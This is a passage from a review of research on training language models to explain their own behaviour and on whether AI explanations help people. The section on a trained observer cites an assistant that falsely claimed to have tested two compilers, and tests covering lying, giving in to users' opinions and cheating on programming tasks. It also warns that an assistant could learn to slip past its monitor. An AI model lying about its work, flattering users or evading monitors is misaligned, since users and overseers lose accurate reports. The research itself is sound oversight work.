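The models did not need to read the patched activation to get this advantage. When the researchers left the activation out of the question, Qwen still scored 60 per cent on itself and Llama 45 per cent. Each score was higher than the other model's score with the activation included. A model may simply be good at predicting which word it would write, since it can compute that with its own weights.

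### When training changes the behaviour

Li and colleagues trained models to explain how they had behaved before this training. They ran the experiments on the original model and then trained a copy, whose own behaviour could change during training. The lender would have the same problem. If training made its model slightly more willing to approve loans, some of the answers the model was learning would become out of date.

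In *Introspective Coupling* (June 2026), Guo, Ruis and colleagues studied this problem, mainly on Qwen3-8B. They took all the correct explanations used for training from the original model and never updated them. After training, the model's explanations nevertheless matched its new behaviour better than the original model's behaviour.

Suppose the original model answers A when a question includes a hint and B when it does not. It is then trained on the explanation that removing the hint would change the answer to B, but after training it answers B either way. When asked what would happen without the hint, a model that had only memorised its training explanations would still predict a change. Guo and colleagues' models more often predicted that the answer would stay the same, which was now correct.

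The result depended on a regulariser, a term in the loss that discourages unwanted changes:

loss = explanation loss + λ × behaviour penalty

The behaviour penalty measures how far the model's probabilities for its ordinary answers have moved from the original ones, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, the model's behaviour changed much more, and its explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new. With λ at 0.005 or above, the explanations matched the new behaviour better.

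Guo and colleagues tested three kinds of influence. The percentages below cover only the cases where the old and new behaviour required different explanations.

| What might affect the model's answer | Explanations that matched the new behaviour |
|---|---|
| A hint in a multiple-choice question | 79% |
| An instruction that frames a personal story from Reddit, when the model judges who was in the wrong | 82% |
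| The user's stated role, when the model decides whether to refuse a request | 63% |

These figures are therefore not overall accuracy rates. The refusal result is much weaker than the others, perhaps because it is harder to predict whether a long reply amounts to a refusal than to predict a single letter.

To check whether the new behaviour was just easier to explain, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on explanations of the first trained model's behaviour on the hint questions. The copy explained that behaviour correctly 78.5 per cent of the time, while the first trained model did so about 88 per cent of the time without being trained on those explanations.

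They also looked for a connection inside the model by patching activations from one hinted question into another and measuring how much each patch changed the model's answer and its explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 across layers and tokens. Some correlation is unsurprising, because the request for an explanation contains the original question. But the correlation was only 0.527 in the model trained without the regulariser, which suggests that the regularised model used more of the same computation for both tasks.

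The explanations could also cover new behaviour. Guo and colleagues taught a model answers to invented nonsense questions while training it to explain its answers to ordinary ones. It then explained its answers to the nonsense questions correctly 90.5 per cent of the time, although it had never seen an explanation of one. A model that had not learned the nonsense answers performed at chance when explaining them.

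It is less clear when this works. In one experiment, the researchers kept updating the training explanations to match the model's current behaviour but deliberately made some of them wrong. The model's explanations followed its new behaviour when at least 70 per cent of the training explanations were right, but their accuracy collapsed when only 60 per cent were. Yet in another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen on explanations of Llama's behaviour, only 53 per cent of which were right for the original Qwen. Qwen's explanations still followed its own behaviour, although their accuracy fell from 88 to 69 per cent. Random mistakes may do more harm than another model's consistent ones, but the researchers acknowledge that their account is incomplete.

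The method also needs a model whose behaviour varies. If a model refuses every dangerous request no matter who asks, the correct explanation is always "My answer would not change", and the model can learn to repeat that without learning anything about itself.

### Rewarding the model for naming what mattered

A model that can answer "Would removing this hint change your answer?" may still not mention the hint when asked to explain its answer. Cheah and colleagues found this in July 2026 after training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to report whether a word inserted into a question had changed their answer. The correlation between the models' reports and the word's actual effect rose from about zero to 0.54 for Llama, and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But when asked for ordinary explanations, the models had trouble naming the words that had mattered.

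The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning on the explanations. An explanation received a reward of 1 if it mentioned a word that had changed the answer or left out a word that had not, and 0 otherwise. Half the inserted words in the training data had changed the answer, so a model that always mentioned the word, or never did, would receive 0.5 on average. The model wrote 16 explanations for each question, and training favoured those that received higher rewards than the rest.

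After this training, the correlation between influence and mention on new questions was 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. For hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", Cheah and colleagues reported correlations of 0.66 for Llama and 0.61 for Qwen. These hint figures are less certain because they reported the same pair, to three decimal places, for the earlier yes-or-no training, so one of the two pairs may be a copying error.

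Training on random words helped Llama slightly in explaining the influence of hints (a correlation of 0.18) but did not help Qwen, and training on hints did not help either model explain the influence of random words. The explanations also became shorter, particularly when the model mentioned no influence. Shorter explanations are less likely to mention something that didn't matter, but they might give a loan applicant less useful detail.

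The researchers recorded which words influenced the models' answers before training, but did not measure how much those answers later changed. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the answers changing to match the old records. Cheah and colleagues suggest repeating the experiments throughout training, which would avoid this problem but require more computation.

### Training on natural behaviour

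A lender cannot plant every influence in advance, so Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the results of CHIVE, their automated search for what causes surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations. Claude Opus investigated Qwen3-8B, while the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B investigated itself. Self-investigation matters because the developer of a leading model may have no stronger model to investigate it.

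In the simpler version of the training, the model predicted, yes or no, whether a particular edit to the prompt would change its behaviour. Each model trained on about 37,000 to 40,000 examples. Both then did much better on new investigations, including ones based on conversations from an automated tool that tries to provoke bad behaviour. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations.

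The training also improved performance on hint tests, which it had not included. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always said yes when asked whether removing a user's opinion would change its answer. After training, it said yes in 82 per cent of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9 per cent of those where it hadn't. The large model became better at ranking the cases but still tended to say no, and it said yes in only 11 per cent of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

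The researchers also trained the models to answer an open question, "Why did you do that?", by listing causes and the experiments that supported them. Users would probably find this kind of answer the most valuable, because it could reveal a cause that nobody had thought of. The large model's accuracy in identifying whether a hint had caused its answer rose from 59 to 68 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for Opus. The small model didn't improve. It listed the user's opinion as a cause for 84 per cent of the answers that the opinion had changed and 82 per cent of those it hadn't.

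On new investigations, the open explanations helped weak AI judges predict what the models would do but made strong judges' predictions worse. Karvonen and colleagues think confident, specific claims that were often wrong misled the strong judges. This may be partly because the training material included the AI investigator's explanations as well as the results of its experiments. For now, the lender would be wiser to train its model to answer questions about particular changes than to write general accounts of its decisions.

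### A separate observer

The lender's model has to be helpful and polite as well as accurate, and these aims can conflict when someone asks it to admit a mistake. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) presents a way to separate them. The researchers added an observer role to Qwen3.6-27B, alongside the usual user and assistant. The observer answers questions about the assistant in the third person, and training rewards it only for accuracy.

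In one conversation, the assistant recommended a compiler and falsely claimed to have tested two, including a table of timings in its reply. If a user asks whether it really ran the tests, the assistant may repeat the false claim. An observer model with the same weights can access the assistant's earlier activations but has no reason to repeat the claim.

The training began with questions about what the assistant would do next and about hidden instructions it might be following. For example, the researchers told the assistant to talk like a pirate, and the observer had to explain the assistant's style without seeing the instruction. Reinforcement learning then taught the observer to reason about harder questions, including CHIVE questions about edited prompts. For the CHIVE questions, the observer estimated the probability that the assistant would show a behaviour, and it lost more reward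 the further its estimate was from the real rate. A separate part of the training kept the assistant close to its original behaviour throughout.

The tests covered five areas that were not part of the training, including giving in to a user's opinion, lying, and cheating on programming tasks. The table gives each method's mean AUROC score for answers given without reasoning first.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
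|---|---|
| The observer | 0.907 |
| The same training applied to the assistant itself | 0.877 |
| Training the assistant to be honest in general | 0.864 |
| An outside monitor that reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| An activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

The observer's largest gains were in recognising when a user's opinion had changed the assistant's answer, and when an irrelevant consideration, such as a donation that depended on the result, had shifted the assistant's numerical estimates. The activation oracle was better at predicting features of a reply before the assistant wrote it. It was right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the observer.

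Letting the observer reason did not help. With reasoning, it scored 0.823, almost the same as GLM-5.3, a larger model that read the transcript and scored 0.822. The researchers think reasoning did not help partly because the observer then had to state a single rough probability, while the main test used the exact probabilities it gave to each answer. They tested only one model, and the cheating test had just 40 cases, so the ranking could change with other models or larger tests.

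Training the observer also made the assistant easier to monitor. When the researchers asked the new assistant directly about its behaviour, the AUROC was 0.892, up from 0.776. They don't know how much of this improvement came from the assistant describing itself better and how much from changes in its behaviour. They advise against rewarding or punishing the assistant according to the observer's reports, because it might learn to behave in ways that the observer misses.

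### Do models have privileged access to themselves?

The observer might do well because it can use the assistant's internal state, or because training taught it what this assistant tends to do. Karvonen and colleagues describe the standard test for distinguishing these explanations, which Felix Binder and colleagues used in 2024. Researchers train two models on the same results from experiments on the first model, then have both predict the first model's behaviour in new cases. Since both had the same evidence and training, a better score for the first model suggests privileged access.

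Li and colleagues' results on hints show that the inference is safe only if the other model is equally good at the task. The table gives the share of cases in which each trained model correctly predicted both whether removing the hint would change the answer and what the new answer would be.

| Model being explained | Explained by Qwen3-8B | Explained by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.7% | 14.6% |
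| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 33.1% | 18.2% |

Qwen explained itself much better than Llama explained Qwen, but Qwen also explained Llama better than Llama explained itself. By Binder's test, only Qwen had an advantage in explaining itself. Li and colleagues instead compare each explainer's scores on the two models, and point out that each did better on itself. But Llama's margin was under four percentage points, and its predictions of the new answer were no better than chance. Llama may have failed to learn the task, in which case its poor score on Qwen is weak evidence that Qwen had special access to itself.

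Karvonen and colleagues ran Binder's test with the same two models on yes-or-no questions from CHIVE, with 23,944 training examples for each. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. Llama could evidently learn to predict Qwen on a suitable task.

*Introspective Oversight* found a large gap in the other direction. The observer, which had access to the assistant's activations, scored more than 0.2 higher than two larger models that were trained on the same data but saw only the transcript. Those models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, scored 0.684 and 0.647. Both did worse than the outside monitor, which also saw only the transcript and had no such training. This suggests that something besides the lack of access lowered their scores, such as training that suited them badly, so the gap probably overstates the benefit of access.

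Guo and colleagues' fresh copy of Qwen makes a fairer comparison because it started from the same weights as the model it was explaining. It still did about ten percentage points worse than that model. The two were not trained identically, so this isn't quite Binder's test, but the copy had the more relevant explanations.

| Study | Models compared | What they had to predict | Did a model explain itself better? |
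|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B | Whether a hint affected the answer | No |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B | The effect of a patch | Yes, both did |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | The effect of removing a hint | Only Qwen |
| Guo and colleagues | A trained Qwen3-8B and a fresh copy | The effect of removing a hint | Yes |
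| *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* | Qwen3.6-27B and two larger models | Lying, cheating and similar behaviour | Yes |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | The effect of varied edits | No |

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from Li and colleagues'. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that a broad task needs more data. Any private information might help only after both models have learned the target's general habits, which are quick to learn with hints.

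The advantage may also depend on the kind of question. A model can say how it would complete "Rome is the capital of" just by completing the sentence, and it can predict its answer to a multiple-choice question with the hint removed in much the same way. But many CHIVE questions ask how a long reply would change if someone edited one detail, and a model can't easily work out a whole reply without writing it. If this is right, the advantage should be largest for short answers and disappear for long ones. The model would also be redoing the task more than introspecting, though this is still useful to someone who wants an accurate prediction.

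### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could start by running Binder's test on one pair of models while changing one thing at a time. They could move gradually from hints to varied edits, from short replies to long ones, and from small training sets to large ones. They should first check that each model can learn to explain itself, and include a close relative of each, as Li and colleagues did with the older Llama. If a model's advantage appeared only with more data, that would support Karvonen and colleagues' second suggestion. If it disappeared whenever the other model was equally capable, there may never have been an advantage.

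Even a clear advantage would not show that the model had consulted its earlier internal state, because it could come from redoing the task. To tell these apart, researchers need pairs of runs with the same text but different causes. For example, they could change activations in the lender's model during half of its decisions, so that the applicant's home town affects the outcome, and keep only pairs of changed and unchanged runs in which the model wrote exactly the same words. They would then stop interfering and ask, "Would a different town have changed your decision?" They could find the right answer for each run by repeating it with a different town and the same interference, if any.

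A model that reads only the text cannot distinguish the two runs, so it will be right half the time. Redoing the decision won't help the lender's model either, because the interference has stopped. Its only advantage is that its activations from the original decision are still available when it answers, so if it is right 80 times in 100, it must have used them. The researchers would also need to show that an equally strong but irrelevant change doesn't make it answer yes more often. If the model is right only half the time even after plenty of training, its successes elsewhere probably come from what it has learned about its usual behavior or from redoing the task.

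## Testing whether explanations help the people who use them

A faithful explanation may still not help the person who reads it. Suppose the lender's model correctly reports that it refused an application because of the debt figure. A loan officer may conclude from this that the model is reliable, and approve the refusal without checking whether the figure is right. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to test the people who use them as well as the models.

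### What to measure

Satisfaction is the easiest to measure, since researchers only have to ask people to rate an explanation. They can examine people's mental models by asking them how the system works or why it might fail. In a prediction test, people say what the system will do with a new case. Reliance is what people do with the system's advice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes it from trust, which is an attitude. An officer might distrust the system and still accept everything it recommends because she has forty applications to get through by lunch. Joint performance is how often the person and the system together reach the right decision.

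People can rely on advice too little or too much. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, define over-reliance as the share of a system's wrong answers that people accept.

These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose an explanation makes officers more willing to agree with the model, raising the share of its correct recommendations they accept from 85 to 95 per cent and the share of its wrong ones from 50 to 80 per cent. Whether the explanation improves their decisions depends on how accurate the model is.

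| Model's own accuracy | Right decisions per 100, without explanation | Right decisions per 100, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68 + 10 = 78 | 76 + 4 = 80 |
| 60% | 51 + 20 = 71 | 57 + 8 = 65 |

In each sum, the first number counts right recommendations that officers accept, and the second counts wrong ones that they reject. With the better model, joint performance rises slightly, although over-reliance rises from 50 to 80 per cent. The officers do only as well as the model would alone, so their review does not improve accuracy. With the worse model, the same explanation reduces the number of right decisions by six in every hundred. Vasconcelos and colleagues raise this problem about earlier studies in which explanations improved performance. If the AI was more accurate than the people, the explanations may only have encouraged blind trust.

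### The Explanation Scorecard

Experiments take time, so developers also need a way to judge explanations during design. Klein, Hoffman and Mueller proposed one for DARPA's programme in *Scorecard for Self-Explaining Capabilities of AI Systems* (2021), which ranks systems by how well they support users' self-explanation. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023) refined the scorecard's seven levels and used them to rate 34 published systems, giving each the highest level it reached.

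| Level | What it could mean for the lender | Example from a published system | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Surface features | A list of the facts the program looked at | A fraud detector marks each feature of a payment as risky or legitimate | 9 |
| 2. Instances of success | Applications it judged correctly | A traffic monitor points out the cars behind its "congested" label | 3 |
| 3. Instances of failure | Applications it got wrong | Viewers see a game-playing agent fail and lose reward | 2 |
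| 4. AI reasoning | The lending rule | A credit system prints the three conditions for a good application | 6 |
| 5. Diagnosis of failures | "We wrongly refused these people because the credit bureau counted unused credit as debt" | None stopped at this level | 0 |
| 6. Exploration | A calculator in which the applicant can vary her income | A loan system says that an income of $45,000 instead of $30,000 would have been enough | 12 |
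| 7. Interactive adaptation | The applicant points out a mistake, and the lender's system improves its decisions and explanations | Users of an image search mark its results as right or wrong, which teaches it what they want | 2 |

Failures rank above successes because a failure can disprove a user's theory about the system. One system for self-driving cars explained why accidents had happened, but it was rated level 6 because it also let users change the scenario. The paper gives the total for the top two levels as 11, but its individual ratings add up to 14.

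The ratings involve a lot of judgement. The first two raters agreed only about half the time, and the team reached full agreement by discussing cases and changing the definitions. A higher level is not always more informative. A single sentence about an income of $45,000 counts as level 6, but an applicant would learn more from the whole rule at level 4. The paper leaves open whether higher levels give people better mental models. Few developers had studied such questions, and only 11 of the 165 reports in the initial search described experiments with people.

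Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) object in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* that the Scorecard reduces each system to a single number. Their scoresheet instead has separate entries for whether users can learn how the system works and how well, which kinds of question it answers, and whether it produces its explanations automatically. Unlike the Scorecard, it also covers how faithful the explanations are and what the developers have done to ensure this.

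They filled it in for six systems. ChatGPT, which they asked for travel recommendations, gave many kinds of explanation, but there was no evidence that these matched its reasons. A service robot's planner kept a reliable log, but a developer had to put together each explanation by hand. A single number would not show this difference between the two systems.

Winikoff and colleagues also suggest checking for pairs of cases where the system behaves differently but its explanation mentions only what the two cases have in common. If the lender's model refuses one applicant "because her income is 35,000" and approves another with the same income, the explanation has left something out. So far only its creators have used the scoresheet. It is better than the Scorecard for comparing products or writing a contract, but neither can show whether an explanation helps anyone.

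### Explanations with no information

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested deliberately empty explanations, like the reason in Langer's photocopier study. Its 189 participants chose the best age for fictional Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the right answers. One group of 63 also read useful explanations, such as that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another group read that claiming at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run", which only repeats that 70 is the right answer. The third group read no explanations. Everyone then did ten new cases without help.

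Participants who read useful explanations were wrong by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for empty explanations and 2.87 for none. The difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant (p = 0.0025). The difference between useful explanations and none was not quite significant (p = 0.073), although useful explanations led to significantly higher accuracy bonuses. Yet the two groups that read explanations were within half a point of each other in satisfaction with the AI agent, on a seven-point scale.

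Participants who did well on the test tended to say that the practice had prepared them well. If they had read explanations, they also tended to say that these had helped, whichever kind they had read. So a high rating may show only that the task went well. For example, loan applicants who were approved would probably rate their explanations higher than those who were rejected.

### Explanations that increase agreement with wrong answers

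In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as their participants, to avoid the problem of an AI that outperforms the people it helps. People did better with the AI's help, but explanations did not increase this benefit. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found much the same with text from ChatGPT. They gave 308 people eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. Some answers included an explanation, some included links to sources, some included both and some included neither.

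| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(Agreement with bare answers was higher when they were wrong because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Participants rated the justifications for wrong answers 5.51 out of 7 and those for right answers 5.52, so they apparently could not tell good explanations from bad. Providing sources alone worked best, even though people clicked on them only about 28 per cent of the time. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites research in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support, so providing links does not fully solve the problem.

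In Miller's terms, these explanations were justifications of the answers. The result is therefore a warning about the explanations chatbots normally write, but it may not apply to a faithful account of how a decision was made.

False explanations can be even more persuasive. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 1,192 people rate whether 20 headlines or trivia statements were true, then revise their ratings after feedback from an AI. About half the feedback was deceptive. Some participants saw only a label, "true" or "false", while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an older language model. Deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than either deceptive labels or honest explanations. Scoring well on a test of careful thinking did not reliably protect people. Explanations were less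 persuasive when their conclusions did not follow from their premises.

The researchers filtered the explanations for quality, so the study shows what a careful deceiver could do rather than how misleading an ordinary chatbot is. One of the printed examples also appears to have its labels reversed. "The black box in a plane is black" is labeled true, and an explanation that the box is bright orange is labeled deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. If other items had the same error, some of the persuasive "deceptive" explanations were correct.

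### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Vasconcelos and colleagues think earlier explanations failed because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. They tested this with mazes. An AI that was right 80 per cent of the time suggested which exit a maze led to, and for some participants it also highlighted the path to that exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

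In the first of five studies, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance on small or medium mazes. It reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, where checking whether the path crossed a wall was much easier than solving the maze. The benefit disappeared when the researchers replaced the path with written directions ("left, up, right"), which are tedious to check. In another study, people relied less on wrong suggestions when a right answer earned them more money.

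The maze is a favourable case because every wrong suggestion came with visible proof that it was wrong. Explanations from language models rarely include such proof, but in Kim and colleagues' study, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People relied less on answers with these explanations than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or none.

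An explanation therefore seems to reduce over-reliance when it makes the system's mistakes easy to see. For example, a loan officer with the application in front of her can check "The applicant's debt of 20,000 is over the limit" in seconds by comparing the two figures, but "The applicant's overall financial profile suggests elevated risk" gives her nothing to check.

### Written reasoning, one-sided arguments and two-sided ones

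*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of text that language model users now see. Participants, in five groups of 25, judged whether the model DeepSeek R1 had correctly answered eight hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but could seldom solve the problem themselves.

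| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

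Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures don't support this, because people who saw the reasoning accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation. Two-sided arguments look more promising, with acceptance of wrong answers falling from 54.2 to 46.9 per cent. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference is about seven judgements and could easily be chance.

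Participants said whether each text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83 per cent of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5 per cent of the written reasoning. A different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the arguments afterwards, so they could not have been a record of how R1 reached its answers. When participants found the written reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers but judged only 55.8 per cent correctly, compared with 66.7 per cent when they found it unhelpful.

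### The overall effect of working with AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining the two helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), in which AI agents find and analyse new studies as they appear, puts the average loss at 0.35 standard deviations.

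This comparison is demanding because a pair can fall short of the better partner and still do better than the person alone, which Vasconcelos and colleagues describe as the usual result. The averages also do not measure the effect of explanations, because they compare human-AI pairs with people or AI working alone. To isolate that effect, researchers have to compare people who get the same advice with and without explanations, as Bansal, Kim and their colleagues did.

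The averages undermine one common argument for explanations, that a person who reviews an AI's decisions will catch its mistakes and keep its correct decisions. People often don't do either well enough to justify the review.

### Three competing remedies

AI decision aids usually recommend a decision and justify it. This is quick, and when the AI is much more accurate than the user, agreeing with it is usually sensible. An applicant who only wants to know why she was refused has no decision to make, so over-reliance is less of a worry. An officer who has to decide on the application should get a justification that is easy to check.

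Designers can also make people think before they agree, for example by making them wait for the explanation. In a study that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, such measures reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. People performed best with the versions they liked least. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) identifies another problem in its title. For example, an officer who knows that an applicant has just repaid a loan might forget to consider this after reading three good reasons for a refusal.

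The second remedy is to give evidence for and against each option and let the user decide. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) cites work on this approach, called "hypothesis-driven decision support". Its main advantage is that the officer has to weigh the evidence before she has a recommendation to agree with, and can add what she knows. Palod and colleagues' result supports it only indirectly, because their participants saw the AI's answer before the arguments. The approach also takes longer, and a language model can argue well for almost anything, so a case that should clearly be refused might seem hard to decide.

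The third remedy is to let users explore the system's failures, as Mueller and colleagues recommend. An officer who has seen the model misread joint debts will know to check them next time, even when its explanation seems fine. This is worth the effort for someone who will review thousands of decisions, but not for an applicant with one. None of the experiments described above tested this remedy, and users may see failures without noticing the pattern behind them.

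An officer could combine the last two remedies by training on failures and then weighing the evidence in each case. For applicants, a short justification they can check is probably best.

### An evaluation plan for the lender

Suppose the lender wants its language model to apply the lending rule and its officers to review the results. The right decision is then the one the rule gives on verified figures, so the lender can tell when the model is wrong. It should test the explanations for faithfulness before testing them with officers. Otherwise, if officers do badly, it won't know whether the cause is the content of the explanations or how officers use them.

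*Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020) recommends a comparison group without explanations, and suggests varying how much information explanations contain. The lender could assign officers at random to six groups:

| What officers see | What the group is for |
|---|---|
| The application only | Measures how well officers do alone |
| A recommendation | Shows the effect of advice |
| A recommendation with an empty explanation, such as "This application does not meet our criteria" | Shows the effect of having any explanation at all |
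| A recommendation with the model's explanation | Tests the explanation |
| Evidence for and against approval, with no recommendation | Tests the second remedy |
| A recommendation with the model's explanation, after practice on the model's failures | Tests the third remedy |

The other groups should practise for the same amount of time on randomly chosen applications. If officers' rates of accepting wrong recommendations typically vary by about 25 percentage points, the lender needs about 100 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Few lenders have 600 loan officers, so most would have to recruit and train outsiders or test fewer designs.

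Each person would do four tasks:

1. Decide 40 applications, of which the model gets 30 right and 10 wrong.
2. Predict the model's decisions on 10 altered applications, without seeing any explanations. Some should change only one of two failed tests.
3. Describe two kinds of application that the model is likely to get wrong.
4. Rate their satisfaction.

If the model is wrong less often in everyday use than in the test, the lender should calculate users' accuracy separately for the cases the model gets right and the cases it gets wrong, then weight the two results by how often each kind of case occurs in everyday use.

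The lender should decide what counts as failure before it sees any results, and a high satisfaction score does not make up for a failure. The explanation fails if it does not reduce acceptance of wrong recommendations by at least 10 percentage points compared with the recommendation alone. It also fails if officers who read it predict the model's output no better than those who read the empty explanation. If officers with the explanation make fewer right decisions than either officers alone or the model alone, the arrangement fails, and the lender should use whichever does better alone or redesign the review.

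Explanations for applicants need a separate, simpler test. The lender could show volunteers the original applicant's figures and tell them she was refused, give half of them the explanation, and ask everyone which changes would get her the loan. If those who read the explanation are just as likely as the others to choose a pay rise alone, the explanation has failed.
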